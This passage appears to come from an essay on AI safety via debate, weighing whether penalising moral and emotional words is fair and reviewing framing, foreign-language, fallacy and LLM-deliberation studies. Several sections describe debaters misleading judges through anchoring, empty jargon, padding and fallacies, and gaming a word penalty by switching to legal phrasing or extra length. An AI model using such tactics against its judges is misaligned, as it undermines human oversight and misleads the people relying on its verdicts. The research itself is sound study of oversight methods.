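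As a possible fix, Priest then had GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, rewrite all 36 versions of each of 500 complaints in one plain, neutral, polite style before the complaint was decided. When GPT-4o-mini also made the decisions, the education gap shrank by 94% and the status gap by 87%, measured on the three-step scale of remedies. The status gap in how often complainants won a payment fell less, by about half, from 0.80 to 0.42 percentage points. A repeat on 100 complaints was too small to confirm the improvement.

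The other decision-maker in this test, a model called Jev that gives a probability for each remedy, reacted differently. Before the rewriting, it slightly favoured the older and better-educated styles. Afterwards, it favoured the younger and less-educated ones by nearly as much. A style that looks plain to its designer can still bias a particular judge, so anyone who imposed it on AI debaters would have to test it on the judge they planned to use.

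Putting every version of a complaint into the same plain style also produced no clear improvement in the consistency of either model's decisions. Priest suggests that each rewrite is one more wording for the model to react to. Before the rewriting, GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about payment for two versions of the same complaint 4.1% of the time. Using three standard styles and taking a majority vote reduced this only to 3.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

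The rewritten complaints mostly kept their factual force. Priest told the rewriting model to preserve every claim, with its strength and certainty. To check, he strengthened some complaints by adding a documented bank error and weakened others by making the problem the writer's own mistake. These changes affected the decisions almost exactly as much after rewriting as before. Two other models compared rewritten complaints with the originals. At least one found an important factual change in 6.5% of cases, but both did in only 0.2%. Chen and Eger likewise found that raters saw little loss of content when arguments were rewritten to change their emotion.

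This is good evidence that a model can remove heated language from a complaint without losing the facts. It is much weaker evidence about moral claims, because the decision-makers had to decide whether a bank had made an error and what it should do about it, not whether it had betrayed a customer's trust. The rewritten complaints were also less emotional, and Priest warns that distress can be a sign of a vulnerable customer, which some regulators expect firms to notice. He recommends giving the plain version only to the automated system and keeping the original for the record and for any human reviewer.

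AI debates could copy that arrangement by having one judge read a neutral version of A's speech and another read the original. If the judges reached the same verdict, "betrayed" probably made little difference. If they disagreed, the designer would know the word mattered, but would still have to find out whether it had informed or misled the second judge.

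## Whether neutral wording favours consequentialist answers

Critics of the penalty say that it favours consequentialist arguments. Debaters who argue from outcomes use words such as "benefit", "cost" and "lives saved", which most people read as neutral, while those who argue from duties need words such as "betray" and "violate", which sound like accusations. A penalty on moral language would therefore put the duty-based side at a disadvantage, even when both sides argue equally well.

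The critics claim that the penalty takes more points from duty-based arguments, which we can check by counting words. They also claim that neutral wording leads judges to more consequentialist verdicts. This might happen even when neither debater loses any points, so only experiments can test it.

### Counting both sides

Suppose each debater in the hospital case gets a second sentence of twenty words.

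- A adds: "It violated its duty of honesty and used sick people as test subjects, when each had the right to refuse."
- B adds: "One death is a real cost, but 200 people are alive today because the hospital ran the trial this way."

Each speech is now 40 words long. The table shows what three invented word lists would flag, with λ at 0.02 as before.

| Words on the list | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | A's deduction | B's deduction |
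|---|---|---|---|---|
| betray, cruel, unjust | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| The same, plus duty, right, violate | 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| The same six, plus benefit, cost, save | 4 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The critics are right about the scoring, at least for these speeches. Lengthening the list of duty words makes the gap four times as large, and adding three outcome words closes most of it. None of the lists includes "used", which is too common a word to flag. Yet "used sick people as test subjects" may be the gravest accusation in A's speech.

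"Benefit" and "cost" look neutral because people mostly see them in budgets and drug leaflets, where they aren't used to accuse anyone. But B relies on an unstated moral premise, that saving enough lives can justify deceiving patients. If B had to state this premise as "It is right to deceive 40 patients if that saves 200 others", the second list would flag "right", and the judge might have doubts.

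A designer could make the list of penalized words fairer by adding words like "save" and "cost", as in the last row. But this would also make the penalty more damaging, because debaters on medical questions could hardly write a sentence without those words.

### "Kill" and "save"

The best-known evidence that wording shifts moral verdicts comes from trolley cases. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave people dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half the participants read a version worded in terms of killing and half read one worded in terms of saving. The outcomes were identical, but the wording strongly influenced their answers. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2016) describes one of these cases. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and pulling a lever would send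 it onto a side track, where it would kill one. More people agreed with pulling the lever when the text spoke of saving the five than when it spoke of killing the one.

This result helps the critics if a word list flags "kill" and ignores "save". But each word describes only half of what happens, so "save" isn't a neutral replacement for "kill". A neutral description would be closer to "five people live and one dies". The experiment shows that the choice between two plain words can change an answer, though it didn't test the effect of removing moral words. Demaree-Cotton also points out that Petrinovich and O'Neill asked people to choose an action, which differs from judging whether an action is wrong.

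Describing the options positively or negatively has a modest average effect on moral judgments. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In studies that showed each person only one version, the wording moved judgments by half a standard deviation, or by 0.22 standard deviations after correcting for unpublished studies.

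More than 200 of the roughly 240 results behind that average come from versions of a single puzzle, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In it, a disease threatens 600 people. When the options were described as lives saved, 72% of participants preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When the same options were described as deaths, only 22% preferred the certain one. Both options are about outcomes, one certain and one a gamble, so the average is weak evidence about conflicts between outcomes and duties.

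*Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals* reports a result from Kusev and colleagues that is closer to the critics' worry. People were more willing to sacrifice one life when the description stated the outcomes of the choice more explicitly. If a penalty led both debaters to fill their word limits with outcomes, a judge might lean towards B even if neither debater used heated language.

### Dilemmas in a foreign language

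Researchers can also keep a dilemma's content fixed and change how emotionally people respond to it. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, gave people dilemmas in either their native language or one they had learned later, on the theory that a foreign language stirs less emotion. They used the footbridge case, in which the only way to stop a trolley from killing five people is to push a heavy man into its path.

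In the first experiment, with 317 people in four countries, 20% of those reading in their native language would push the man, compared with 33% of those reading in a foreign one. Without one group of 18 people, whose difference was implausibly large, the figures were 21% and 31%. In the second experiment, with 725 native speakers of Spanish or English, the figures were 18% in the native language and 44% in the foreign one. The difference was larger among people who knew the foreign language less well.

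The same 725 people also considered the lever case, where the language made no difference. 81% chose to divert the trolley in their native language and 80% in the foreign one. Costa and colleagues think this is because pulling a lever is less upsetting than pushing a man, so there was less emotion to remove. They acknowledge that so many people already chose to divert the trolley that there may have been little room for an increase.

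Later research found a smaller effect with the same limits. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined studies of 9,672 people and found an average shift of 0.23 standard deviations towards utilitarian answers. The shift was 0.32 in personal dilemmas such as the footbridge, with no reliable effect in impersonal dilemmas or everyday moral judgments. The hospital case doesn't involve pushing anyone, and if the secret enrolment is wrong, it is wrong because of what the staff concealed. These results therefore give little reason to expect more neutral wording to change the verdict much.

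There is also evidence against the explanation in terms of emotion. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that a foreign language dulled people's emotions in both trolley cases but changed their answers only in the footbridge case, and the loss of emotion didn't account for that change. In further scenarios, the language mattered when the act broke a social or moral norm, so Geipel and colleagues suggest that a foreign language makes norms harder to call to mind. According to *Using a Foreign Language Changes Medical Judgments of Preventative Care*, another experiment found that people's overall physiological arousal was higher in a foreign language, which hardly fits the idea that they react less emotionally in one.

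If Geipel and colleagues are right, critics of the penalty can make a different argument. A list that removes "duty", "right" and "violate" takes away words that remind a judge of norms, which could weaken A's case even if the judge's feelings were just as strong. But nobody has shown that deleting such words has the same effect as reading in a foreign language, and results from one kind of experiment may not carry over to another. *The affect of negativity* (2021) found that a foreign language raised utilitarian choices in the footbridge case but did not change the effects of positive and negative wording.

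### More concern for outcomes, or less for norms

A person who pushes the man off the footbridge may care a great deal about the five, care unusually little about killing, or be readier than most people to act. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, point out that the standard trolley cases can't separate these explanations. For example, people with strong psychopathic traits give more utilitarian answers, but probably not out of concern for the general welfare.

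Gawronski and Ng describe a method that does separate them, the CNI model, which uses four versions of each dilemma. In two versions of one dilemma, a hospital director can stop a virus from spreading by giving an infected student a drug that will kill her. The virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other. The remaining two versions reverse acting and refraining. The student will die unless the director sends her home for treatment, but doing so risks spreading the virus, which is again either deadly or mild.

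Someone who gives the drug only when the virus is deadly, and sends the student home only when it is mild, is responding to outcomes. Someone who never gives the drug and always sends her home is following a norm against letting her die or killing her. Someone who refuses to act in all four versions prefers inaction. From people's answers, the model estimates a probability for each pattern: C for consequences, N for norms and I for inaction. In a case like the footbridge, the probability of acting is

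P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

A person acts if she decides by outcomes, or if she decides by neither outcomes nor norms and has no preference for inaction.

Suppose C is 0.1, N is 0.8 and I is 0.5. Then 19% of people push the man. Raising C to 0.4 brings the share to 46%, but so does lowering N to 0.2 while C stays at 0.1. An experimenter who saw only the rise from 19% to 46% could not tell which change had caused it.

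Supporters of the penalty could call it an improvement if calm wording made judges weigh outcomes more carefully, but if it made them forget about norms, it would distort the question that A and B are debating. Geipel's explanation favours the second possibility, as does the title of a later study, *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*. More people push the man under either explanation, but if they have merely lost sight of a rule, it would be misleading to say that cooler reading makes them more consequentialist.

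### What happens when models confer

Many AI debates will have AI judges, which may not react as people do. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, all now well behind the leading ones. Each model rated how acceptable an act was on a scale from 1 to 7, first alone and then in a group of two or three copies of itself. The copies exchanged arguments over six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment, then each gave a private rating.

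Groups of models rated sacrificing one person to save many as more acceptable than single models did. The overall shift was 0.31 on a log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 1.4. In personal dilemmas, the shift was 0.59, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. There was no significant change in impersonal dilemmas, as in the research on foreign languages.

Keshmirian and colleagues measured how much the arguments focused on harm, how abstract they were and how much emotion they showed, and concluded that these features didn't explain the models' shift towards counting lives. Abstractness, for instance, had almost no relation to the ratings. This is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that the shift happens because models write more coolly and abstractly in discussion.

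Their results on emotion are mixed. One program for labelling emotions classified 39% of the solo arguments as disgusted and 37% as neutral. In groups, disgust fell to 19% and neutral arguments rose to 51%, which looks like the cooling that critics describe. But a second program classified fewer arguments as neutral in groups, 62% instead of 82%, because many more expressed approval. Both programs detected less negative emotion in groups, but this could easily be a result of the change in verdict, since a model arguing that an act is acceptable has less reason to express disgust at it.

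The sample discussion they print is warm in tone. Two agents consider a case in which an enemy doctor will take both of a parent's children for fatal experiments unless the parent chooses one to hand over. The agents' ratings climb from 2 to 6 as they praise the choice as "moral resilience" and a sign of parental love. A list of condemning words wouldn't flag any of that praise.

Only some of the shifts were plainly consequentialist. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when the benefits were large, but groups of Llama 3.3 also grew more favourable to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes. Each group consisted of copies of one model trying to reach agreement, with no opponent or separate judge. The study is evidence against the idea that neutral wording alone explains why groups of models accept more harm. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because it didn't vary the wording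 while keeping everything else the same.

### Debate formats and one-sided advisers

Whether models answer simultaneously or in turn can change their moral verdicts, even without any rule about wording. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) reports more than 30,000 debates in which models assigned blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". When two models answered at the same time and then read each other's replies, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3.1% of disputes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 became the most likely of the three to follow a verdict it had just read. Nearly 90% of its debates with Claude ended in agreement after one round when Claude spoke first, compared with only about 40% when GPT-4.1 did.

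Sachdeva and van Nuenen also recorded which values the models appealed to. GPT-4.1 more often invoked consent, personal boundaries and autonomy, and models that changed their verdict after arguing with it often adopted these values. This is mild evidence against the critics, since consent and boundaries are closer to A's kind of argument than to B's. But GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict when the models answered simultaneously, so its opponents might have adopted whatever values it favoured. The study didn't measure whether duty-based or outcome-based answers won.

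In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two chatbots built from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from duties and one that reasoned from outcomes. In their first experiment, 124 people each discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots. The researchers separately estimated each person's attachment to duties and to outcomes by comparing answers to dilemmas in which a harmful act produces a greater good with answers to dilemmas in which it doesn't.

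Each chatbot initially strengthened the outlook it argued for by the same large amount (a partial eta squared of 0.43). Both shifts were still present two weeks later. The shift towards duties had partly faded and the shift towards outcomes had not declined significantly, but the two declines were similar enough in size that this difference may not be meaningful.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group who didn't talk to a chatbot. Everyone then considered 11 new policies a local government might adopt, from gun restrictions to legal euthanasia. The duty-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to duties, which made them less willing to vote for each of the 11. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect on any of the policies. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of duties are wary of taking part in anything that might be wrong, whereas those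 who think in terms of outcomes can disagree about what a policy will do. The duty-based answer in the dilemmas was always to refuse to act, so the duty-based chatbot may have taught people some reluctance to act along with respect for duties.

These chatbots could use whatever moral vocabulary suited their outlook, and neither was generally better at changing people's minds. If a penalty took away words that duty-based arguments rely on more heavily, it would disturb a contest that was roughly even without it.

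### Calm duties and heated outcomes

Supporters of the penalty can reply that nothing forces A to sound angry or B to sound calm. The debaters could have opened the hospital debate like this, again in twenty words each:

- A: "None of the 40 patients had consented to the trial, and the one who died had come only for treatment."
- B: "Anyone who condemns this hospital would let 200 people die, which is a cruel price for one man's missing signature."

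All three word lists would flag only "cruel", so B would lose 0.10 and A would lose nothing. The unequal penalty therefore comes from habits of speech, which training can change. A debater that loses points for "betrayed" should soon learn to say "had not consented" instead.

This is a good reply in the hospital case because hospitals record consent on forms, so a debater can state its absence as a fact, and most judges already know why it matters. But someone who abandons an old friend in trouble, or jokes about a colleague's grief, breaks no procedure that a debater could cite. A penalty would therefore weaken arguments about loyalty, gratitude and respect more than arguments about consent or contracts, and debaters might learn to turn every moral question into a question about whether people followed procedure.

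The reply also suggests that critics have misidentified which side is penalized. In the hospital case, the debater who argues from duties is also the one making an accusation. But suppose a doctor keeps a patient's infection secret, as the rules require, and the patient's wife catches it and dies. The accuser will probably argue from outcomes and call the death cruel and needless, while the defender will say that the doctor kept a promise. The shortest list would penalize only the consequentialist here, while the longer lists would also penalize a defender who used the word "duty".

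A penalty on condemning words favours whoever argues that nobody did wrong. It will favour consequentialists when someone is accused of breaking a rule to get a good result, and their opponents when someone is accused of causing suffering by following a rule. It would tend to put consequentialists at a disadvantage in debates about animal farming, where they are often the ones using words like "atrocity".

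### Testing the penalty itself

None of these experiments penalized moral wording and then measured which answers won. The closest ones changed a few words, the language, or who a model deliberated with. *It's not right but it's permitted* reports that a highly emotional tone had a significant but subtle effect on people's moral judgments, so a direct test would need to be large.

Such a test could start with one debater model and train four copies of it, changing only the penalty:

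- no penalty on wording
- a penalty on condemning words
- a penalty on condemning words and outcome words
- a penalty on equally common words with no moral meaning, to show how much any restriction on vocabulary hurts a debater

In half of the cases, the accuser would argue from duties and the defender from outcomes, as in the hospital debate. In the other half, the roles would be reversed, as with the doctor who kept the secret. The researchers would assign sides at random and keep the order of speaking fixed, because Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that order alone can change verdicts. They would count the judge's verdicts before subtracting any points, because the deductions themselves would favour one side. Detecting a fall in the duty-based side's win rate from 50% to 45% would take about 1,600 debates for each copy, and more if cases were repeated.

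If the penalty on condemning words made duty-based answers do worse both when they accused and when they defended, the critics would be right that it favours a moral theory. If accusers did worse whichever theory they used, the penalty would favour acquittal. Writing each case in the four versions of the CNI model would also show whether the judge had begun to give more weight to outcomes, give less weight to norms or be more reluctant to recommend action.

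The researchers could then let the debaters choose their own sides, to see whether they start avoiding the more heavily penalized answer.

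## Whether moral and emotional wording misleads judges

The case for a penalty depends on how judges react to heated wording. A designer has good grounds to discourage a word like "betrayed" if it makes judges reason worse, but if the word draws their attention to something true, penalizing it makes their reasoning worse.

People who say that emotional wording misleads judges may mean that it makes an argument more convincing than plain words would, that it hides a mistake in the argument, or that it changes what the judge thinks of the act under discussion. These effects can occur separately. For example, a judge can miss a mistake in an argument and still find the argument weak. Wording that makes an argument more convincing does no harm if the judge would otherwise give the argument too little weight.

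### Does emotion convince?

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, measured how changing an argument's emotion but not its content affects how convincing readers find it. They collected 250 pairs of arguments from five sets of English and German texts. The arguments in each pair took the same side on the same topic, but only one was emotional. GPT-4o rewrote the emotional one to be calmer and the calm one to be more emotional. Readers then said which argument they found more convincing in the original pair and in versions with one or both arguments rewritten. They never compared an argument with its own rewrite, because doing so might have led them to answer based on whether they thought emotion should count.

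The change in emotion made no difference to which argument readers preferred in 54% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the set. In the three sets of parliamentary speeches, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. In arguments from an online debate portal, it helped and hurt about equally often. In a German set on health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of comparisons and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that the topics in that set often call for factual evidence, which emotion can't provide.

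The 8-point advantage may overstate how much emotion helps in parliament. People sometimes change their minds when they compare similar texts twice, and the scoring counts any change as a sign that emotion helps if they first preferred the emotional argument, or that it hurts if they first preferred the calm one. Suppose readers first preferred the emotional argument in 60 of 100 pairs and changed their minds at random 30% of the time. Emotion would then seem to help in 18 cases and hurt in 12, even if it had no effect. The German result could be partly due to the same problem, if readers of that set first preferred the calm argument more often.

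Chen and Eger also gave the comparisons to eleven language models, all now old. On average, the models were about as sensitive to emotion as people were, but on individual comparisons they matched people's answers little better than chance. An AI judge like these would poorly predict which emotional arguments sway a human judge. When the sample answer in the prompt mentioned a logical fallacy, two of the weaker models began to respond differently, and emotion hurt arguments more often than it helped them. A designer who warns an AI judge about emotional reasoning may therefore penalize emotion even without deducting points for it.

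The 2025 experiment didn't separate justified emotion from unjustified emotion, so when emotion helped an argument, readers may have been making a mistake or correcting one. The same researchers took up this distinction in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (Chen and Eger, 2026). They asked people to rate how well background information justified an argument's emotional appeal, using 1,176 pairs of arguments and backgrounds. In 893 comparisons between two arguments with the same background, raters considered the stronger emotional appeal less justified only 20.7% of the time.

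This counts against treating intensity as a fault in itself. But the background usually supported the argument, so strong emotion was plainly out of place in fewer cases. When raters judged appeals to anger, they also seemed to care more about social and cultural acceptability than about whether the strength of the appeal fitted the evidence. In a statistical model of their overall ratings, acceptability had a weight of 0.60 and fit with the evidence had a weight of 0.14. This fits Mill's suspicion that people who claim to judge whether anger is excessive are often judging whether it is respectable. The study can't show whether the appeals misled anyone, because the raters assessed the emotion and not its effect on them.

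### Does emotion hide mistakes?

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, tested whether emotion makes bad reasoning harder to spot. They took 200 short arguments from educational websites, 40 for each of five fallacies: generalizing from too little evidence, attacking the person, appealing to popularity, mistaking the cause, and arguing in a circle. Four language models produced 800 emotional versions. Some added a personal story or a vivid image, while others substituted loaded words for ordinary ones, for example "hate" for "don't like". Three people read each argument, picked the fallacy from a list that included "none", and rated how convincing the argument was.

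The researchers scored detection with a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Take circular arguments. Precision is the share of the arguments labelled circular that really were circular, and recall is the share of the truly circular arguments that got the label. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 averaged 0.563 across the categories for the original arguments and about 0.48 for the emotional ones, a relative drop of 14.5%. This doesn't mean that people missed 14.5% more fallacies.

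The emotional versions of the arguments were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. This may be because the arguments were poor to begin with. The average rating was 1.67 out of 5, and most ratings were the lowest possible. Emotional wording might make more difference to a good argument with one hidden flaw.

Of the three techniques, loaded words reduced detection of flaws the most for three of the four models, even though they were the least convincing. They are the technique closest to what a penalty on moral wording would remove, so this result is some of the best evidence for the penalty. A judge could sincerely say that the loaded words hadn't persuaded her and still have missed a flaw because of them.

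The harm may have been smaller than the scores suggest. People labelled about 87% of the arguments as fallacious, so they usually noticed a flaw, and many of their errors must have come from confusing one fallacy with another. Such confusion matters less in a debate, where a judge rarely needs to classify a flaw. Some rewrites may also have changed the reasoning. In a preliminary check of eight models, the original fallacy survived in 89% of rewrites. If a loaded word turned one fallacy into another, a reader who correctly named the new one would have lost credit. Chen and colleagues chose the models and techniques that preserved the reasoning best, so such changes were probably less common in the main study.

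The readers also reported which emotion they felt most strongly. Those who felt fear or sadness were worse at naming the fallacy, with F1 scores of 0.283 and 0.337, compared with 0.437 for readers who felt no emotion. The penalty is mainly meant to restrain anger, but angry readers scored higher, at 0.501, and found the arguments less convincing than unemotional readers did. However, the researchers couldn't assign people to feel angry, and some readers may have become angry because they had spotted a bad argument.

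According to *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, people become sceptical of online news when it contains angry expressions, but one study linked readers' own anger to a poorer ability to tell true headlines from false ones. A judge might therefore be more wary of an angry debater than of a calm one who makes her angry.

The targeted penalty can miss some mistakes, because wording can be warranted and still hide an error. Suppose Debater A writes, "The hospital betrayed 40 patients, so nobody can trust any of its other trials." The facts support "betrayed", but A is generalizing from one trial to all of them, and an indignant judge may let that pass. An assessor who checked only whether the word fitted the facts would deduct little or nothing.

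Debate addresses this by rewarding B for pointing out the bad inference. The readers in the fallacy experiment had no opponent to help them.

### Outrage and false news

The evidence from social media is much larger in scale but further from a judge's situation. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, analysed more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets from the United States. They classified links by professional organizations' ratings of each website's quality and didn't check individual articles. On Twitter, the odds that a reply contained outrage were on average 1.86 times as high for links to misinformation sites as for links to trustworthy ones. Posts that provoked outrage also spread further for both kinds of site. On Facebook, links that drew more angry reactions were shared more often by people who hadn't opened them.

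These results are correlations, and they concern the outrage that posts provoked. A calm report of a cruel act can also make readers furious, so the results don't isolate the effect of wording.

McLoughlin and colleagues also ran two experiments with headlines that fact-checkers had rated true or false. In one, 730 people were more willing to share headlines that provoked outrage, whether the headlines were true or false. In the other, 745 people rated how accurate the headlines were, and outrage did not significantly change how well they told true from false. But the margin of error was nearly as large as the gap between people's ratings of true and false headlines, so outrage could still moderately help or harm accuracy.

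The accuracy experiment is more relevant to AI debate, because a judge has to decide who is right. People may share an outrageous story to show which side they are on, even if they suspect it is false. A judge who gives a private verdict has much less reason to signal a side.

False claims often come with emotional language. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a review in which misinformation contained more emotional rhetoric than factual information did in 14 of 15 studies. Someone reading health advice online might reasonably treat outrage as a weak warning sign. It would be a much weaker sign in AI debate, because a model can write an equally indignant speech for either side.

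### Misleading a judge without outrage

The only experiment here that used human judges and full AI debates didn't test outrage at all. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a tactic meant to exploit a weakness in human judgment:

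- anchoring, which relies on people's tendency to stick to the first information they receive
- technical or legal jargon that added no substance
- extra length
- fallacies, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's case

The tactic sometimes helped the truthful debater and sometimes the other, so the researchers could separate its effect from the effect of being right. Each of the 369 judges read one debate and named the culprit. On average, the tactics raised the chance of winning for the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

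The estimates for the separate tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant on its own, and there was no evidence that the tactics differed in strength. The experiment supports the general claim that rhetoric can sway judges, but it doesn't show which kind of rhetoric a designer should ban.

Liu and colleagues also screened the debates. They had six language models judge each manipulated debate and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate for tactics that had already worked on at least one model, and an average attempt at manipulation would probably have a smaller effect. This screening is less of a problem when applying the result to AI debate, because training also selects the tactics that win.

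The judges were right about half the time, which is close to guessing. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, though this gap may be partly due to differences between the stories, since there were only four and each kept the same speaking order throughout. People who have little idea of the answer are probably easier to sway than people who have nearly made up their minds, and many judges would have little idea of the answer to a hard moral question.

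A penalty aimed only at heated wording wouldn't apply to any of these tactics, and it could encourage them. A debater that can no longer gain by writing "betrayed" might instead write that the hospital "breached its fiduciary obligations to the enrolled cohort", which makes a similar accusation with the added authority of legal language. None of the three word lists for the hospital case would flag that sentence.

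The formula rewards extra length, because m counts flagged words per 100 words. If A adds 20 unflagged words to its 20-word sentence, m falls from 5 to 2.5, and the deduction for "betrayed" at λ = 0.02 falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The added words may also win votes. Counting total flagged words or giving both debaters a fixed length would remove the formula's reward for length.

Warning judges might work better than penalizing debaters. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and judges who had just voted against a debater may have been more willing to call that debater biased. Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, which suggests that telling judges what to look for could help.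 It is harder to say what would take the place of physical evidence in a dispute about consent.

### Does emotion change moral verdicts?

In the detective debates, judges had to identify the culprit. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, instead gave seven models moral questions and varied only the narrator's feelings. One version of a case read "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" and another read "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy." The models rated each version's moral acceptability from 1 to 7.

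Across 4,678 contested everyday situations, positive emotions usually raised the ratings and negative ones usually lowered them. The ratings shifted most for Qwen-3-8B, by +1.21 and −1.15 points, and much less for stronger models such as GPT-5.1 (+0.12 and −0.24). Today's leading models are stronger still.

Some of this shift may be reasonable. A judge who reads that a parent cut off a teenager's internet "out of anger" learns something about the parent's motive, and many people think motives affect whether an act is wrong.

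The results are harder to excuse in a second test, which used groups of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to buy dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four claims in a group. The model then rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in up to 20% of groups. For GPT-5.1, the figure was 3% or 4%.

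People didn't show the same pattern. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original situations, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. But only four people took part, rating 100 situations each, and they differed a good deal. One raised their ratings by 0.85 points when the narrator felt something negative, while another lowered them by 0.26. Four people are too few to show that humans in general aren't swayed by the narrator's emotions.

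In this experiment, the emotions were those of the person who acted, and the models were given no arguments. The models found acts more acceptable when that person felt remorse, even though remorse is a negative emotion. A debater could still use this effect. If B wrote that the doctors "think about that patient every day", a susceptible AI judge might judge the hospital less harshly. A penalty based on a list of condemning words would miss that appeal but penalize A for "betrayed".

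A short conversation can also change moral verdicts. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9, where higher meant worse. The participants then discussed each of four cases with a chatbot for five minutes. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue for leniency when a person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when it argued for leniency. Both changes were still there two weeks later. Participants found the chatbot that argued with them no more convincing than one that had chatted to them about topics like cats and dogs.

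The chatbot nearly always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people rate a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled out this drift as the explanation. A larger limitation is that the comparison conversations were about an unrelated topic, so some people might have changed their ratings after five minutes of neutral discussion of the case. No opponent answered the chatbot, and the researchers didn't compare heated wording with calm wording. Still, the experiment suggests that a speaker can change people's moral verdicts without seeming especially convincing.

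### Sounding sure

Moral wording can also sound authoritative without being angry. A training experiment in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, by De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind, shows how a reward can encourage such wording. The researchers took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. A small model argued each dilemma from five moral theories, including utilitarianism and Kant's theory of duty. It wrote eight answers at a time and compared them in pairs, and training rewarded the answers the model judged better argued.

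Words such as "must" and "should" became more frequent by 1.01 standard deviations between the first and second pass through the dilemmas. Much of that increase was associated with longer answers, and controlling for length reduced it to 0.26 standard deviations. Reversing the order of the options also changed the model's verdict less often after training, in 6.6% of ambiguous cases compared with 14.3% before.

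The model's moral judgment didn't improve to match. After training, its accuracy at choosing the right moral for a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It accepted a user's framing of a problem somewhat more often, in 7.5% of cases instead of 5.2%. It also judged other people's arguments less consistently. Reversing the order of two arguments changed its preference 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9%.

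This result is a reason for caution about rewarding debaters for arguments that a model finds impressive. It is weaker evidence that the word "must" does harm, because the wording and the accuracy changed during the same training, and nobody tested whether removing "must" would have restored the lost accuracy. The researchers also trained only one small model, once for each setup, and without an opponent.

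Most of the changes in style went in the same direction under all five moral theories. Kantian vocabulary even became rarer when the model was arguing as a Kantian. So the model hadn't adopted an ethics of duty, though it sounded more like someone laying down duties. This bears on whether a penalty favours consequentialists, because it suggests that a list of penalized words that includes "must" would affect trained debaters on both sides, including those who argue that a hospital *must* save as many people as it can.

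### Accurate moral language on a moral question

None of these experiments tested the case on which supporters and opponents of the penalty disagree most, in which a judge hears an accurate moral accusation in a debate about a moral question. This case is hard to test because researchers can't check moral verdicts against an answer key, as Carro and colleagues found with their judge.

Researchers could avoid part of this problem by changing the facts. They could write the hospital debate in four versions. In two, the trial was secret, and in the other two, the patients had signed consent forms that explained it. Within each pair, A would say "betrayed" in one version and use plain words in the other. B would give the same reply in all four. The table gives invented percentages of judges who decide that the hospital acted wrongly.

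| A's wording | Secret trial | Signed consent forms |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55% | 20% |
| "Betrayed", if the word informs judges | 67% | 20% |
| "Betrayed", if the word misleads judges | 67% | 32% |

In the second row, the word matters only when the facts support it. In the third, it adds 12 points whatever the facts are, so judges are responding to the word itself. An experimenter who ran only the secret trial would see a rise from 55% to 67% in both cases and couldn't tell them apart. The experiments with euphemisms have a similar limitation.

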